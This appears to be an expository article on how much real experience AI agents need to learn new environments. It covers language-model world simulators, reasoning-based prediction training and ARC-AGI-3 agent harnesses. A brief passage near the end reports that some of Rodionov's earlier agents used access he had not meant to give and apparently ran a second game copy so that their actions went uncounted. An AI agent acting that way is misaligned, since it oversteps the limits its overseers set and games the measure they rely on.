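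Learned rules also carry over to changed situations, while habits may not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested trained agents on altered Atari games, which were often made easier. In the road-crossing game Freeway, three agents scored between 31 and 33 in the normal version. When all the cars stood still, one scored 7 and the others scored zero. A person who understands that the cars are the only danger would walk across.

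### Does childhood count as training?

The dispute over the teenage driver applies to games too. One side counts evolution, childhood and culture as training, so an adult learning a new game is like a network that has finished its main training and needs only a small adjustment. On this view, people with less experience should learn more slowly, and infants do. *The emergence of use of a rake-like tool* followed infants as they learned to fetch an out-of-reach toy with a rake. When the toy lay clearly apart from the rake, they needed 23 to 35 trials, where an adult would hardly need one. Those trials were spread over four to six sessions, and the infants were 16 to 20 months old when they succeeded. They also grew older between sessions, so practice may not account for all of their progress.

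The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued for the opposing view in a June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. Leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words). Patel calls this close to a million-fold difference.

The human figure assumes that a person hears 2,000 words in every waking hour from birth, at about 15 hours a day for 18 years. Some children will hear far fewer, but even a large error here would be small relative to the gap. The ratio depends more on the figure for machines, rising from 100,000 at 20 trillion tokens to a million at 200 trillion. Patel gives no source for the range.

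A more serious problem is that the two learners end up knowing different things. A language model's training text covers law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages, far more than any one person masters. Nobody has measured how much text a model would need to learn only what one 18-year-old knows. Patel himself notes that a human life is too short for the range of training these models receive.

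The word count also leaves out everything else a child sees, hears and touches. Patel estimates that including it would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, though there is no agreed way to convert a minute of sight or touch into tokens. If people take in 20 to 200 billion tokens and machines 20 to 200 trillion, the gap shrinks to a factor of between 100 and 10,000. Patel argues that sensory data can't be what makes people smart, because blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. That is good evidence that neither sight nor hearing is essential on its own. It doesn't show that a mind could do without all the senses, since a blind child still hears, touches and moves about.

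Patel argues that the human genome, at about three gigabytes, is far too small to hold anything like a trained model's parameters, which take up terabytes. The genome is even smaller than he says. Each of its roughly three billion letters is one of four, so it fits into less than one gigabyte. Patel concludes that evolution found good settings and goals for learning, while the learning itself happens within a lifetime. His argument rules out that people inherit a finished network, but a small genome could still carry assumptions that would take a very large amount of data to learn from scratch. EMPA's concepts, for example, fit into a small language, and Tsividis and colleagues put the potential gain from building in human-like abilities at a thousandfold.

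Patel also discusses the teenage driver, and his comparison depends heavily on which hours one counts. He estimates that the teenager's total is at least 1,000 to 10,000 times below what Waymo and Tesla have needed, even when it includes 16 years of everyday experience as well as driving practice. Sixteen years contain about 90,000 waking hours. At 30 miles an hour, a billion miles of driving takes about 33 million hours, or nearly 400 times as long, so his ratio holds if the companies needed several billion miles. It is easier to find out how much data they used than how much they needed, because a large fleet keeps recording even when the extra miles don't improve the system.

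Patel's best reply doesn't depend on these totals. He says that even after its main training, a model learns each new skill less easily than an educated adult does, which shouldn't happen if that training only makes up for evolution and childhood. An adult who can program doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language, whereas AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and grading rules for each new skill. A student may practise a textbook problem once or twice, but a model in reinforcement learning may attempt it hundreds or thousands of times. He adds that larger networks alone would not close the gap.

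This comparison is the most relevant to learning in an unfamiliar environment, but Patel's evidence for it is indirect. He cites the companies' job listings and spending, but a company has reason to keep buying examples as long as they improve its product, even if a model could have learned the basics from a tenth of them. He also counts only training that changes a model's weights, which leaves out in-context learning, or what a model learns from its current input. A direct test would give an adult and an already trained model the same new game and count the actions each takes, as the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark does with first-time human players.

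## Can a language model's reasoning serve as the simulator?

People learn a new game quickly partly because they already know about keys, ladders and falling objects. A language model is trained on text about all of these. If it can use what it learned from that text to predict what an action would do, it has a rough simulator for many environments before its first trial, without anyone having to train a new network for each one.

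The simulator can take three forms. An agent can write its predictions into its own reasoning before it acts. It can send its actions to a separate language model, which simulates the environment and describes what happens. Or it can write an executable world model, a program that computes the result of each action.

### A pillow on an armchair

ALFWorld is a text game about household tasks. In one task, the agent has to put a pillow on the armchair in a room that also has a bed, a dining table, two side tables, two drawers and a garbage can. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prints two attempts at this task, one in the real game and one in a simulator.

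In the real game, the agent reasons that pillows are commonly found on beds, goes to the bed and finds two pillows there, as predicted. It then enters "pick up pillow 1", and the game returns "Nothing happens." After asking for help, it enters "take pillow 1 from bed 1", carries the pillow to the armchair and finishes after seven actions. General knowledge is enough to find the pillow, but the agent has to discover this particular game's wording for the command by trying.

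In the second attempt, the agent sends its commands to a language model that Li and colleagues trained to imitate ALFWorld. The simulator rejects a badly worded command, and the agent again finishes after seven actions. The simulated bed holds the same book, laptop and pillows because Li and colleagues gave the simulator a list of everything in the room, including the contents of closed drawers. An agent that enters a strange room has no such list. The simulator uses the list to predict what each command does to the objects on it.

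A program for the same room could store the location of every object. Its rule for "take" might move an object into the agent's hands if the agent is standing where the object is, and otherwise do nothing. This rule covers every object in every room and takes almost no computation to run. A recorded result that contradicts the rule immediately shows that it is wrong. The program also lacks information about what is in an unopened drawer.

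### Early hopes and doubts

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao et al., 2023) presented a well-known early version of the idea, called RAP (Reasoning via Planning). RAP uses one language model both as an agent that proposes actions and as a world model that describes the state each action would lead to. In a puzzle about stacking blocks, for instance, the model can propose lifting a red block off a blue one and then write that the blue block is now free. RAP uses Monte Carlo tree search to explore promising sequences of actions.

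Hao and colleagues reported that a Llama model with 33 billion parameters made better plans this way than GPT-4 did when it only wrote out its reasoning step by step. The improvement came from planning with the puzzle's rules, which were given in the prompt.

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, collected steps from text games and asked GPT-4 to predict the state after each action. They concluded that it was still an unreliable simulator. According to *RLVR-World* (2025), which used the same 31 games, GPT-4 was right in 74% of cases where the action changed nothing, 52% where it changed something, and 65% overall.

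These three figures imply that nothing changed in about 59% of the test cases. A program that always predicted "no change" would therefore have scored about 59%, only six points below GPT-4, but it would have been useless for planning, because a planner needs to know which actions change something.

### World models written as programs

EMPA, the program that learned simple games at a human pace, could describe their rules only in a small language that its designers had made for such games. WorldCoder, which Tang, Key and Ellis presented in 2024, has a language model write the rules in Python, an ordinary programming language. It works roughly as follows:

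1. The agent acts in the environment and records what happens.
2. The language model writes a program that predicts the next state and the reward.
3. The agent runs the program on its recorded steps. If a prediction is wrong, the language model gets the error and revises the code.
4. A planner searches the program for a way to earn the reward, and the agent tries it in the real environment.

The program must also be optimistic, meaning it must predict that some plan will earn the reward. Without this condition, if the agent had never succeeded, a program that predicted no reward for any action would fit all its recordings. The language model must therefore produce a guess about how the agent might succeed, which the agent can then test. The general algorithm of Sun and colleagues relies on the same kind of optimism.

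Tang and colleagues tested WorldCoder on grid worlds and household planning, and found that it needed less real interaction than deep reinforcement learning. It could also transfer its knowledge to a new environment by editing its code. Some of the reduction in interaction comes from the language model's prior knowledge of what things like keys and doors do.

Dainese and colleagues (2024) introduced the name "Code World Models" for programs of this kind, in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search*. They gave a language model a written description of the environment and some recorded play. The model wrote several drafts of the program, and a tree search selected which draft to extend, improve or repair next. They tested this method on 18 environments and found that agents could plan with the resulting programs using little real experience.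 Many of these environments are standard test problems with public code, which may have been in the language model's training data. The ARC-AGI-3 games, for which other agents have written such programs, are a better test because they are new.

An agent can check a program against every recording and then run it millions of times without calling the language model again. Programs work well where a few rules determine what happens, but badly for simulating a customer's reply or a page of search results, where a language model can at least produce something plausible.

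### How accurate are the simulators now?

Li and colleagues measured how often a language model could predict an environment's next response exactly. They used ALFWorld, a simulated science laboratory (SciWorld), a text adventure (TextWorld), a shopping site (WebShop) and a collection of online services (StableToolBench). They prompted seven commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with and without three worked examples. They also fine-tuned small open models, which means that they trained them further on recordings from each environment. The table gives the best commercial result for each environment and the result of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B:

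| Environment | No examples | Three examples | Small model after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 65% | 77% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | 57% | 73% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 18% | 49% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 59% | 66% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

The figures for the commercial models probably understate their knowledge, because a prediction that is right in substance but worded differently counts as wrong. On ALFWorld, GPT-5's score rose from 35% to 67% after three examples. Three examples can't teach much about households, so they probably helped mainly with the format, which the fine-tuned model had seen thousands of times.

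The simulator had also learned from many attempts in each environment. Li and colleagues recorded 40,000 attempts each for ALFWorld, SciWorld and TextWorld, with up to 50 actions per attempt, and 70,000 for WebShop. Accuracy in the three simpler environments levelled off at about 20,000 attempts. Reaching this accuracy therefore took far more than a handful of trials.

Li and colleagues then had seven agents carry out tasks inside the fine-tuned simulator, and replayed the same actions in the real environment. The table gives average success rates:

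| Environment | Acting in the real environment | Acting in the simulator | Simulated actions replayed in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 62% | 58% | 59% |
| SciWorld | 45% | 42% | 41% |
| TextWorld | 99% | 100% | 92% |
| WebShop | 30% | 22% | 20% |

In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the replayed actions worked almost as often as those of agents that received the real result of each step. This is strong evidence that a language model can simulate a whole task accurately enough to plan it, if it has been trained extensively on that environment and, in these two cases, has the location of everything.

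Whether the simulator saves real trials depends on how often people use it. In SciWorld, 1,000 successful attempts from the simulator were as useful for training another agent as the same number from the real environment. But the simulator had learned from 40,000 real attempts, so this experiment alone used far more real experience than it saved. The simulator would save real attempts overall only if it replaced more than 40,000 of them. That is possible, since the ALFWorld simulator also worked well for layouts and room types that were not in its training data.

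Such a simulator may be least useful to the agents that most need practice. Li and colleagues recorded the training attempts with GPT-4o, a fairly capable agent. The weaker GPT-4o-mini often does things that GPT-4o wouldn't, so the training data included fewer examples of what happens next. In a smaller SciWorld experiment with 4,000 training attempts, GPT-4o-mini's replayed actions succeeded only 49% as often as its direct attempts. When the 4,000 attempts came from four different agents, none of them GPT-4o-mini, the figure rose to 81%. An agent learning from scratch will take even more unusual actions, so its simulator also needs to be trained on recordings of poor attempts.

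### Why a shop is harder than a kitchen

If an agent takes a pillow from a bed, the result follows entirely from the rule for "take" and the pillow's location. But if it searches a shop for men's pyjamas under $80, the result depends on the shop's stock, prices and product ranking, which the agent can't work out by reasoning alone.

Li and colleagues give an example from StableToolBench in which an agent asks a service for the identification codes of Japanese banks. The real response begins with ABN AMRO Clearing Tokyo and its code. The simulator returns a correctly formatted list, but it includes codes such as "12345678" and a "Mukamal Bank" that isn't in the part of the real response they print. It had learned the format of an answer but not the facts. More data helps only gradually, because every new product or bank is another fact to learn. Accuracy on StableToolBench was still rising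 after 160,000 examples.

The remedy is to get these facts from the real environment. When Li and colleagues started the WebShop simulation from real search results, GPT-4o's replayed actions succeeded almost as often as its direct attempts. Without those results, they succeeded 56% as often. With the results supplied, the simulator only had to predict what would happen when the agent clicked on a product or chose a size. One real search per task is a small requirement if the agent then tries several purchases in simulation.

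Not every wrong prediction matters. At 79% accuracy per step, only about a fifth of seven-step simulations would be free of error if errors were independent. Yet the replayed purchases succeeded two thirds as often as direct ones. Many of the errors must have concerned details that didn't affect the purchase, as Grimm's idea of value equivalence allows.

Li and colleagues also used the simulator as a last check before an agent bought something, since a purchase ends the task and can't be undone. If the simulator predicted that the purchase would fail, the agent kept looking. This helped the agent avoid some real mistakes, but it learned nothing from the simulation. With up to two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33%, but GPT-5's rose only from 51% to 53%. With at most 200 test tasks, GPT-5's gain is no more than a few purchases, and it almost disappeared when up to 50 checks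 were allowed.

### Correcting the reasoning with real outcomes

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a recording of an agent's play can train a language model to predict either the next action, as a policy does, or the next observation, as a world model does, depending on how the text is arranged. Several teams have used this to improve the predictions an agent makes while reasoning.

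In *Dyna-Mind*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) first gave an agent reasoning that contained no mistakes. At every decision, a language model tried many short sequences of actions in the real environment. Another model wrote up the results as reasoning ("if I go to the bed, I will find a pillow") and chose the best action. Yu and colleagues then trained a smaller model to write this kind of reasoning without trying the actions first.

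The method needs a lot of real interaction. In ALFWorld, it tried 24 sequences of up to two actions each, or up to 48 real steps for every action it finally chose. For a seven-action task like the pillow one, that is up to 336 extra steps. The environment must also return to the same state after each sequence, which is easy in a text game but rarely possible outside a computer.

In the second stage, the agent improves by reinforcement learning. The standard method, GRPO, makes several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Yu and colleagues added a correction step:

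1. The agent writes its reasoning, including a plan and the results it expects.
2. The environment carries out the plan and returns the real results.
3. The agent rewrites its reasoning in the light of those results.
4. Training reinforces successful rewritten reasoning, so that the agent learns to produce it without seeing the results.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a simpler method, RWML, which trains prediction before the agent practises for rewards. The agent first plays without any training and records what happens. For each recorded step, it then reasons about the action and predicts the result. A separate program converts the prediction and the real result into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so the wording doesn't have to match. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the two lists are close enough and 0 otherwise. It can practise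 on the same recordings repeatedly without another real trial.

The table compares both methods with the same reinforcement learning without the training in prediction. τ²-Bench consists of customer service tasks, Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes, and AndroidWorld consists of tasks on a virtual phone. The starting point for Dyna-Mind is the agent after the first stage:

| Method and test | Starting point | Reinforcement learning alone | With training in prediction |
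|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna-Mind, ALFWorld | 74.1% | 87.0% | 90.8% |
| Dyna-Mind, Sokoban | 63.7% | 73.1% | 77.1% |
| Dyna-Mind, AndroidWorld | 24.2% | 27.8% | 31.8% |
| RWML, ALFWorld | 13.0% | 81.0% | 87.9% |
| RWML, τ²-Bench | 31.9% | 38.0% | 43.7% |

The gains of four to seven points in final score are consistent, but they don't show that either method needs fewer real steps. Dyna-Mind runs extra real steps to check its plans. On ALFWorld, RWML first made 6,144 attempts of up to 30 steps each, and then had as much reinforcement learning as the agent that wasn't trained to predict. To show that a method needs fewer real steps, the comparison would have to give both agents the same total number of them, or count how many each needed to reach 81%.

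The results on τ²-Bench come closer to showing that training in prediction reduces the number of trials needed. An agent trained only in prediction, without any reward for completing tasks, scored 38.8%, about the same as one trained only by reinforcement learning. The prediction training used 1,068 recorded conversations. The reinforcement learning run made 200 updates, each based on at least eight conversations, so it used at least 1,600 conversations and probably many more. The reinforcement learning agent may have reached its final score well before the last update, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. In a second evaluation with longer conversations and a different simulated customer, prediction training alone reached 45.3%, compared with 38.0% for reinforcement learning alone. On ALFWorld, prediction training alone reached only 32.6%, far below the 81.0% from reinforcement learning.

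RWML teaches, among other things, which actions an environment accepts. In τ²-Bench, the share of invalid requests to the customer service software fell from 25% to 9%. In ALFWorld, the share of invalid or unhelpful actions fell from 59% to 39%. The agent with the pillow lost time this way when it used the wrong command. Learning such rules is still learning about the environment, but it requires much less than simulating a whole plan.

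Yu and colleagues also measured how well their agents predicted the results of their own plans, on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 0.93 in Sokoban, where the whole board is visible, and solved 97% of the puzzles. In ALFWorld, where much of the room is hidden, it scored 0.36 and completed 63% of the tasks. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that simulation is central to success.

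Their other results suggest a weaker connection between prediction and success. In ALFWorld, a small model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 0.34 for prediction and completed 59% of the tasks. One that had learned from Dyna-Mind's first stage scored only slightly higher for prediction, at 0.37, but completed 79%. Ordinary reinforcement learning then raised the second model's success rate to 87%, while its prediction score rose only to 0.38. Most of the improvement must have come from something other than better prediction, such as more sensible ways of searching a room. Even the final Dyna-Mind agent, which completed 92.5% of the tasks, scored only 0.43 for prediction.

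### Practising with a simulated search engine

The largest of these projects is *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models. The team trained language models on more than 10 million recordings of real interaction to simulate seven kinds of environment, including computer terminals, search engines and phones.

Training a model to simulate also made it a better agent. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 33% to 40%. The share of correct predictions in its reasoning rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. This share covers only steps where the agent explicitly predicted an outcome, so the two figures may refer to different steps. It also doesn't measure how many real trials the agent would need to learn a new task.

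In one task, a better prediction helped the agent set up a mailing list whose address the mail server was rejecting as unknown. Before the training, the agent predicted that the server would look up where to deliver a message before it checked the address, and it kept changing the delivery settings until time ran out. After the training, it correctly predicted that the server checks the address first, so it added the address to the list of valid recipients, and the mailing list worked. This saved the agent many useless attempts, but the prediction relied on knowledge of how this mail server works. The agent would have had less knowledge to use with a program it had never read about.

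The team also used the simulator in place of a real environment. Another agent learned to search the web by practising in invented worlds, for example one in which 430 people had moved to Mars. The simulator made up search results and web pages to match. Because the answers existed only in the invented world, the agent had to search for them instead of relying on memory. Invented details, such as a bank that doesn't exist, do no harm here because the agent is learning how to look for information.

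The agent then took a test on the real web that measured how completely and accurately it filled in tables of facts. It had scored 34% before practice. After practising in the invented worlds, a stage of training that used no real searches, it scored 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for an agent that had practised with a live search engine.

This is the clearest saving in any of these projects, but the simulator had already learned from those millions of recordings, which included real searches. It also gave the agent a more demanding exercise, because the team had instructed it to leave the full answer out of the search results. The agent therefore learned to open pages and read them, while the agent with the live search engine learned to open fewer. An agent might have learned the same habit from a live search engine with shortened results. The team says it aims to create situations that real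 environments seldom provide, not to reduce costs.

The simulator also needs detailed information about the situation it is simulating. When an agent practised using other software tools in simulation, without detailed instructions to the simulator, its success rate on one test fell slightly, from 32.4% to 31.5%. When the instructions described the software's hidden state and what should happen at each step, the success rate rose to 36.1%. The team had derived these instructions from successful attempts in the real software, so the simulator, as in ALFWorld, relied on information already gathered from the real environment.

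The experiment closest to learning in an unfamiliar environment used OpenClaw, a platform for office tasks such as scheduling and sorting email. The simulator had not been trained on OpenClaw. From a small number of real recordings, the team generated 4,000 practice environments. An agent that practised in them improved from 65.4% to 69.7% on one test and from 47.9% to 55.0% on another. When an ordinary Qwen model was the simulator, the agent improved by 1.3 points on the first test and not at all on the second. So a simulator trained on other environments provided useful practice for a new one. The team didn't train an agent on the real platform for comparison, so we can't tell how many real attempts the practice in 4,000 simulated environments could replace.

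## How few actions do reasoning models need in an environment they have never seen?

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, counts real trials, which most of these experiments did not. It puts an agent into a small video game without instructions and records every action. Members of the public who had never played the games provide a human baseline.

### A game without instructions

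The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games. Of these, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and used to test commercial models, and 55 are fully private and reserved for a competition. On each turn, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. It can choose from at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on a cell. Nothing moves until the agent acts, so it can think for any length of time. It gets no instructions on what the keys do or how to win.

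*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes parts of LS20, one of the public games. The player carries a symbol to a goal and can finish the level only if the symbol has the right shape and colour. Touching one kind of marker rotates the symbol, and touching another changes its colour. Moving uses energy, and yellow stations refill it, but each station works only once. A new player sees coloured blocks and has to work out these rules.

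The designers tried to require only an understanding of objects, basic geometry, simple physics such as gravity and bouncing, and the idea that some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of keys, and no conventions such as green for "go". Players in Dubey and colleagues' experiments could recognize a ladder by its appearance, but here players can use only the more general knowledge.

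Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones. The first level is deliberately easy, but the designers ran random players for a million steps and required them to fail at every level after it. To check that two games differed enough, the designers also tested whether a single program less than half as long as two separate solutions combined could solve both.

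About ten people tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. A game qualified if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. The foundation therefore calls the benchmark 100% solvable by humans, but this doesn't mean that a typical person can solve all of it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) completed every level. All ten people who played R11L finished it, but only two of the 14 who played BP35 did.

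### How the score works

The benchmark's score is called relative human action efficiency, or RHAE. For each level that the agent completes, it is

level score = min( 1.15, (h / a)² )

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline. To find h, the foundation ranks the people who completed the level by their number of actions and takes the one in the middle, or the slower of the middle two. Only actions sent to the game count. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, reasoning steps and tool calls are free, so an agent can simulate as many actions as it can afford to compute.

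If a person needs 50 actions for a level and the agent needs 100, the agent scores (50/100)² = 0.25. With 500 actions, it scores 0.01. The maximum score is 1.15, which the agent reaches with 46 actions, so finishing in five doesn't raise its score further. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow a score of 1.32, but the current rules cap the level score itself.

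A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose the level in the example, which scored 0.25, is the fourth of six, and the agent matches the human baseline on the other five. The weights add up to 21, so the game score is (17 + 4 × 0.25)/21, or 86%. The game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that gets stuck can't make up for it by being fast. If it completes only the first five of six levels, it can score at most 15/21, or 71%. The final RHAE is the average over all games.

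A single score that combines completion and efficiency can be hard to interpret. An agent that completes every level but takes twice as many actions as a human scores 25%, while one that takes as many actions as a human but gets stuck after three of six levels scores 29%.

The human baseline is also a composite of middling performances on each level, leaving out everybody who got stuck there, so a typical participant would score well below 100%. Participants received $5 for each game they solved in a 90-minute session, with no bonus for saving actions, so they had a reason to try things quickly instead of thinking long about each move.

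### From 0.5% to 62.7%

A language model always plays a game through a harness, a program that passes on the observations, carries out the actions, and may provide tools and memory. For its official scores, the foundation uses a very basic harness with no tools. It gives every model the same short prompt, which says that the model is playing a game and should win, and carries the model's last reply over to the next turn.

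The table gives official scores on the semi-private games. The date is that of the benchmark's launch for Claude Opus 4.6 and of the model's release for the others, whose scores Zeng and colleagues collected from ARC Prize's results:

| Model | Date in 2026 | RHAE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | March | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | May | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July | 7.8% |
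| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | 62.7% |

A model that completes only the first level of a six-level game, at human pace, scores 1/21, or 4.8%. The best model at launch averaged 0.50%, so it rarely completed even this introductory level at close to human pace.

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same test with another harness, the Provider Adapter. According to the foundation's September post on Astra, this harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, the text it can take into account at one time. These games fill the context quickly, since one screen has 4,096 cells and a hundred screens have more than 400,000. An agent that loses track of its earlier experiments has to repeat them. The model was the same with both harnesses, so its lower score of 62.7% was probably due in large part to a poor record of its own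 play.

A harness can also contain knowledge of the games, so the foundation excludes specialized harnesses from its official scores. Before the launch, it had researchers build harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87. On BP35, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such results partly measure the intelligence of the people who designed the harness. As an extreme example, the foundation published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions.

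### Rules that can be run

Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues presented in September 2026, contains no solutions. It is a set of tools for building an executable world model. Earlier systems such as WorldCoder also had a language model write the rules of an environment as a program, but they followed a fixed procedure. With Schema, the language model decides when to revise the program, when to experiment and when to plan. It can use four operations:

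1. **Write the rules.** The agent writes a program that turns the screen into objects, keeps track of what it can no longer see, and computes the result of an action.
2. **Replay the history.** The harness runs the program on every action so far and lists the wrong predictions. In LS20, one version of the program predicted that a symbol would stay orange, but it turned blue. The program was right about 138 of 139 recorded steps. After the agent had added a rule for the colour changer, it was right about all 139.
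3. **Search for a plan.** The agent sets a target, which may be the end of the level or a situation in which it can test a doubtful rule. The harness then searches the program for a way to get there. On the same level of LS20, it expanded 2,496 simulated positions and found a route of 15 steps.
4. **Act and check.** The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and compares each result with the prediction. At the first wrong prediction, it drops the rest of the plan and returns control to the language model.

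The language model's weights don't change during play. Whatever it learns about a game is in its context, its notes or its program.

Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with the coding programs that the companies offer for their own models, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. These also allow an agent to keep notes and run code. The table gives the RHAE on the 25 public games:

| Model | Claude Code or Codex | Schema |
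|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |

"Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. With the basic harness, the scores were between 1.2% and 20.2%.

With Schema, Claude Fable 5 completed all 183 levels in 9,835 actions, 57% of the human total of 17,135. That is about 54 actions per level, compared with 94 for people. The model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 163 of the levels.

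### Taking Schema apart

To find out which parts matter, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time. They used Claude Opus 4.8, the ten games with the most human actions, and a limit of 2,000 actions per game:

| Version | RHAE |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% |
| Without replaying the history | 62.3% |
| Without the search for plans | 59.2% |
| Rules in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Without stopping at a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

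In the game CN04, the player rotates pieces and fits them together, and one piece grows. The agent with prose kept going back over the rules for connecting pieces and needed 1,219 actions for the fifth level. The agent with a program could list the possible arrangements by computer and needed 279.

The fifth level of LS20 shows that planning can save actions even when the model is already accurate. The agent without the search tool reached this level with a program that predicted all 252 earlier steps correctly. It still had to work out its route itself, including when to meet a moving marker that rotates the symbol, and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for full Schema.

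Another agent, which didn't stop when a prediction was wrong, made a 43-action plan that relied on reusing one of LS20's yellow stations. The first action showed that the station had disappeared, but the agent carried out the other 42 and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of this version's actions came after a wrong prediction in the same plan. It scored lower than the version with no program, perhaps because having a program leads an agent to commit to long plans, which waste many actions if the program is wrong.

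Luck may account for part of these differences. In the main experiment, Schema with the same model averaged 84.8% on the same ten games, 12 points above the full version in this test. The limit of 2,000 actions doesn't explain the gap, because the main run needed at most 956 actions in any of these games to clear the levels it cleared. Zeng and colleagues report no repeated runs on ARC-AGI-3. If one system's score can vary by 12 points between runs, the gaps of 11 to 20 points in the table are weak evidence about which components matter most, although every removal lowered the score.

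### Does the model have to be a program?

Sergey Rodionov had built an agent much like Schema and wanted to know which of its parts were responsible for its success. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions on the public games. All ran inside Codex and could use Python, but they had different duties:

- **Text:** the agent keeps a written description of the game's rules.
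- **Program:** it also maintains an executable world model and code for planning.
- **Simplification:** between levels, it also receives prompts to replace special cases in the program with general rules.
- **Verification:** it also has to reproduce every recorded screen exactly, and gets a fixed format for its program and tools for checking it.

| Model and effort | Text | Program | Simplification | Verification |
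|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

The choice of model and the amount of reasoning often mattered more than the form in which the agent kept its rules. The average of the four versions rises from 34% in the top row to 73% in the bottom row, while the best and worst versions within a row differ by at most 15 points. With GPT-5.5, agents that only had to write text did better than those that had to maintain a program without further help. Writing a simulator takes effort that an agent could otherwise spend on the game.

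Verification came first in every row, sometimes narrowly. It also used 1.8 to 3.3 times as much computation as text did. Rodionov measured computation in "cost tokens", a count of tokens weighted by price.

Rodionov then tried GPT-5.6 Sol with an improved harness. At maximum effort, both the text version and the verification version completed every level:

| Version | RHAE | Actions | Cost tokens |
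|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 96.0% | 10,111 | 30.6 million |
| Verification | 98.8% | 7,758 | 103.5 million |

The text version used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline without being required to maintain a program. Verification saved another 2,353 actions but used about 31,000 cost tokens for each one saved. Like Dyna's extra updates, it is worthwhile only where saving real actions matters more than saving computation.

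The time these agents take shows how much reasoning they substitute for action. In Rodionov's experiments, an agent typically spent almost four and a half hours on a game. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

Some of his earlier agents took shortcuts. At least one used access he hadn't meant to give it, and another apparently started a second copy of the game to use as a simulator, where its actions didn't count. He closed these loopholes before the experiments reported here.

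### A better model and a lower score

Tycho, a third system for the same games, leaves it to the agent whether to build a model at all. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same organised record of its play in four arrangements. In two of them, a separate agent, the builder, wrote the executable model. The right-hand column gives the share of tested predictions in which every cell that the model predicted was correct:

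| Arrangement | RHAE | Levels completed | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No executable model | 79.1% | 157 | |
| The player writes the model | 85.4% | 162 | 14% |
| A builder works when the player asks | 88.5% | 166 | 16% |
| A builder repairs the model after each failed check | 83.1% | 162 | 88% |

Automatic repair produced by far the most accurate models but scored lower than the arrangements whose models were usually wrong somewhere on the screen. A single wrong cell, such as a counter at the edge of the screen, makes a prediction inaccurate, but by Grimm's principle of value equivalence the model can still produce a good plan. The automatic arrangement also called the builder 1,192 times, compared with 147 times on request, and reached its limit on calls to the language model in five games, which may explain some of its lower score.

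The arrangement with a builder on request beat the one without a model by 9.4 points. Lehmann and colleagues resampled the 25 games to see how much this lead depended on which games were selected, and 95% of the results lay between 4.0 and 15.8 points. The other two arrangements also beat the one without a model, but their leads could have disappeared with a different selection of games. The resampling doesn't account for luck within a game, because each arrangement played each game only once.

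It is also unclear how the model helped. In the best arrangement's run of 10,354 actions, the builder recommended a next action in its reports 68 times, and the player took exactly that action 35 times. The player may have benefited less directly, for example from a clearer account of the rules.

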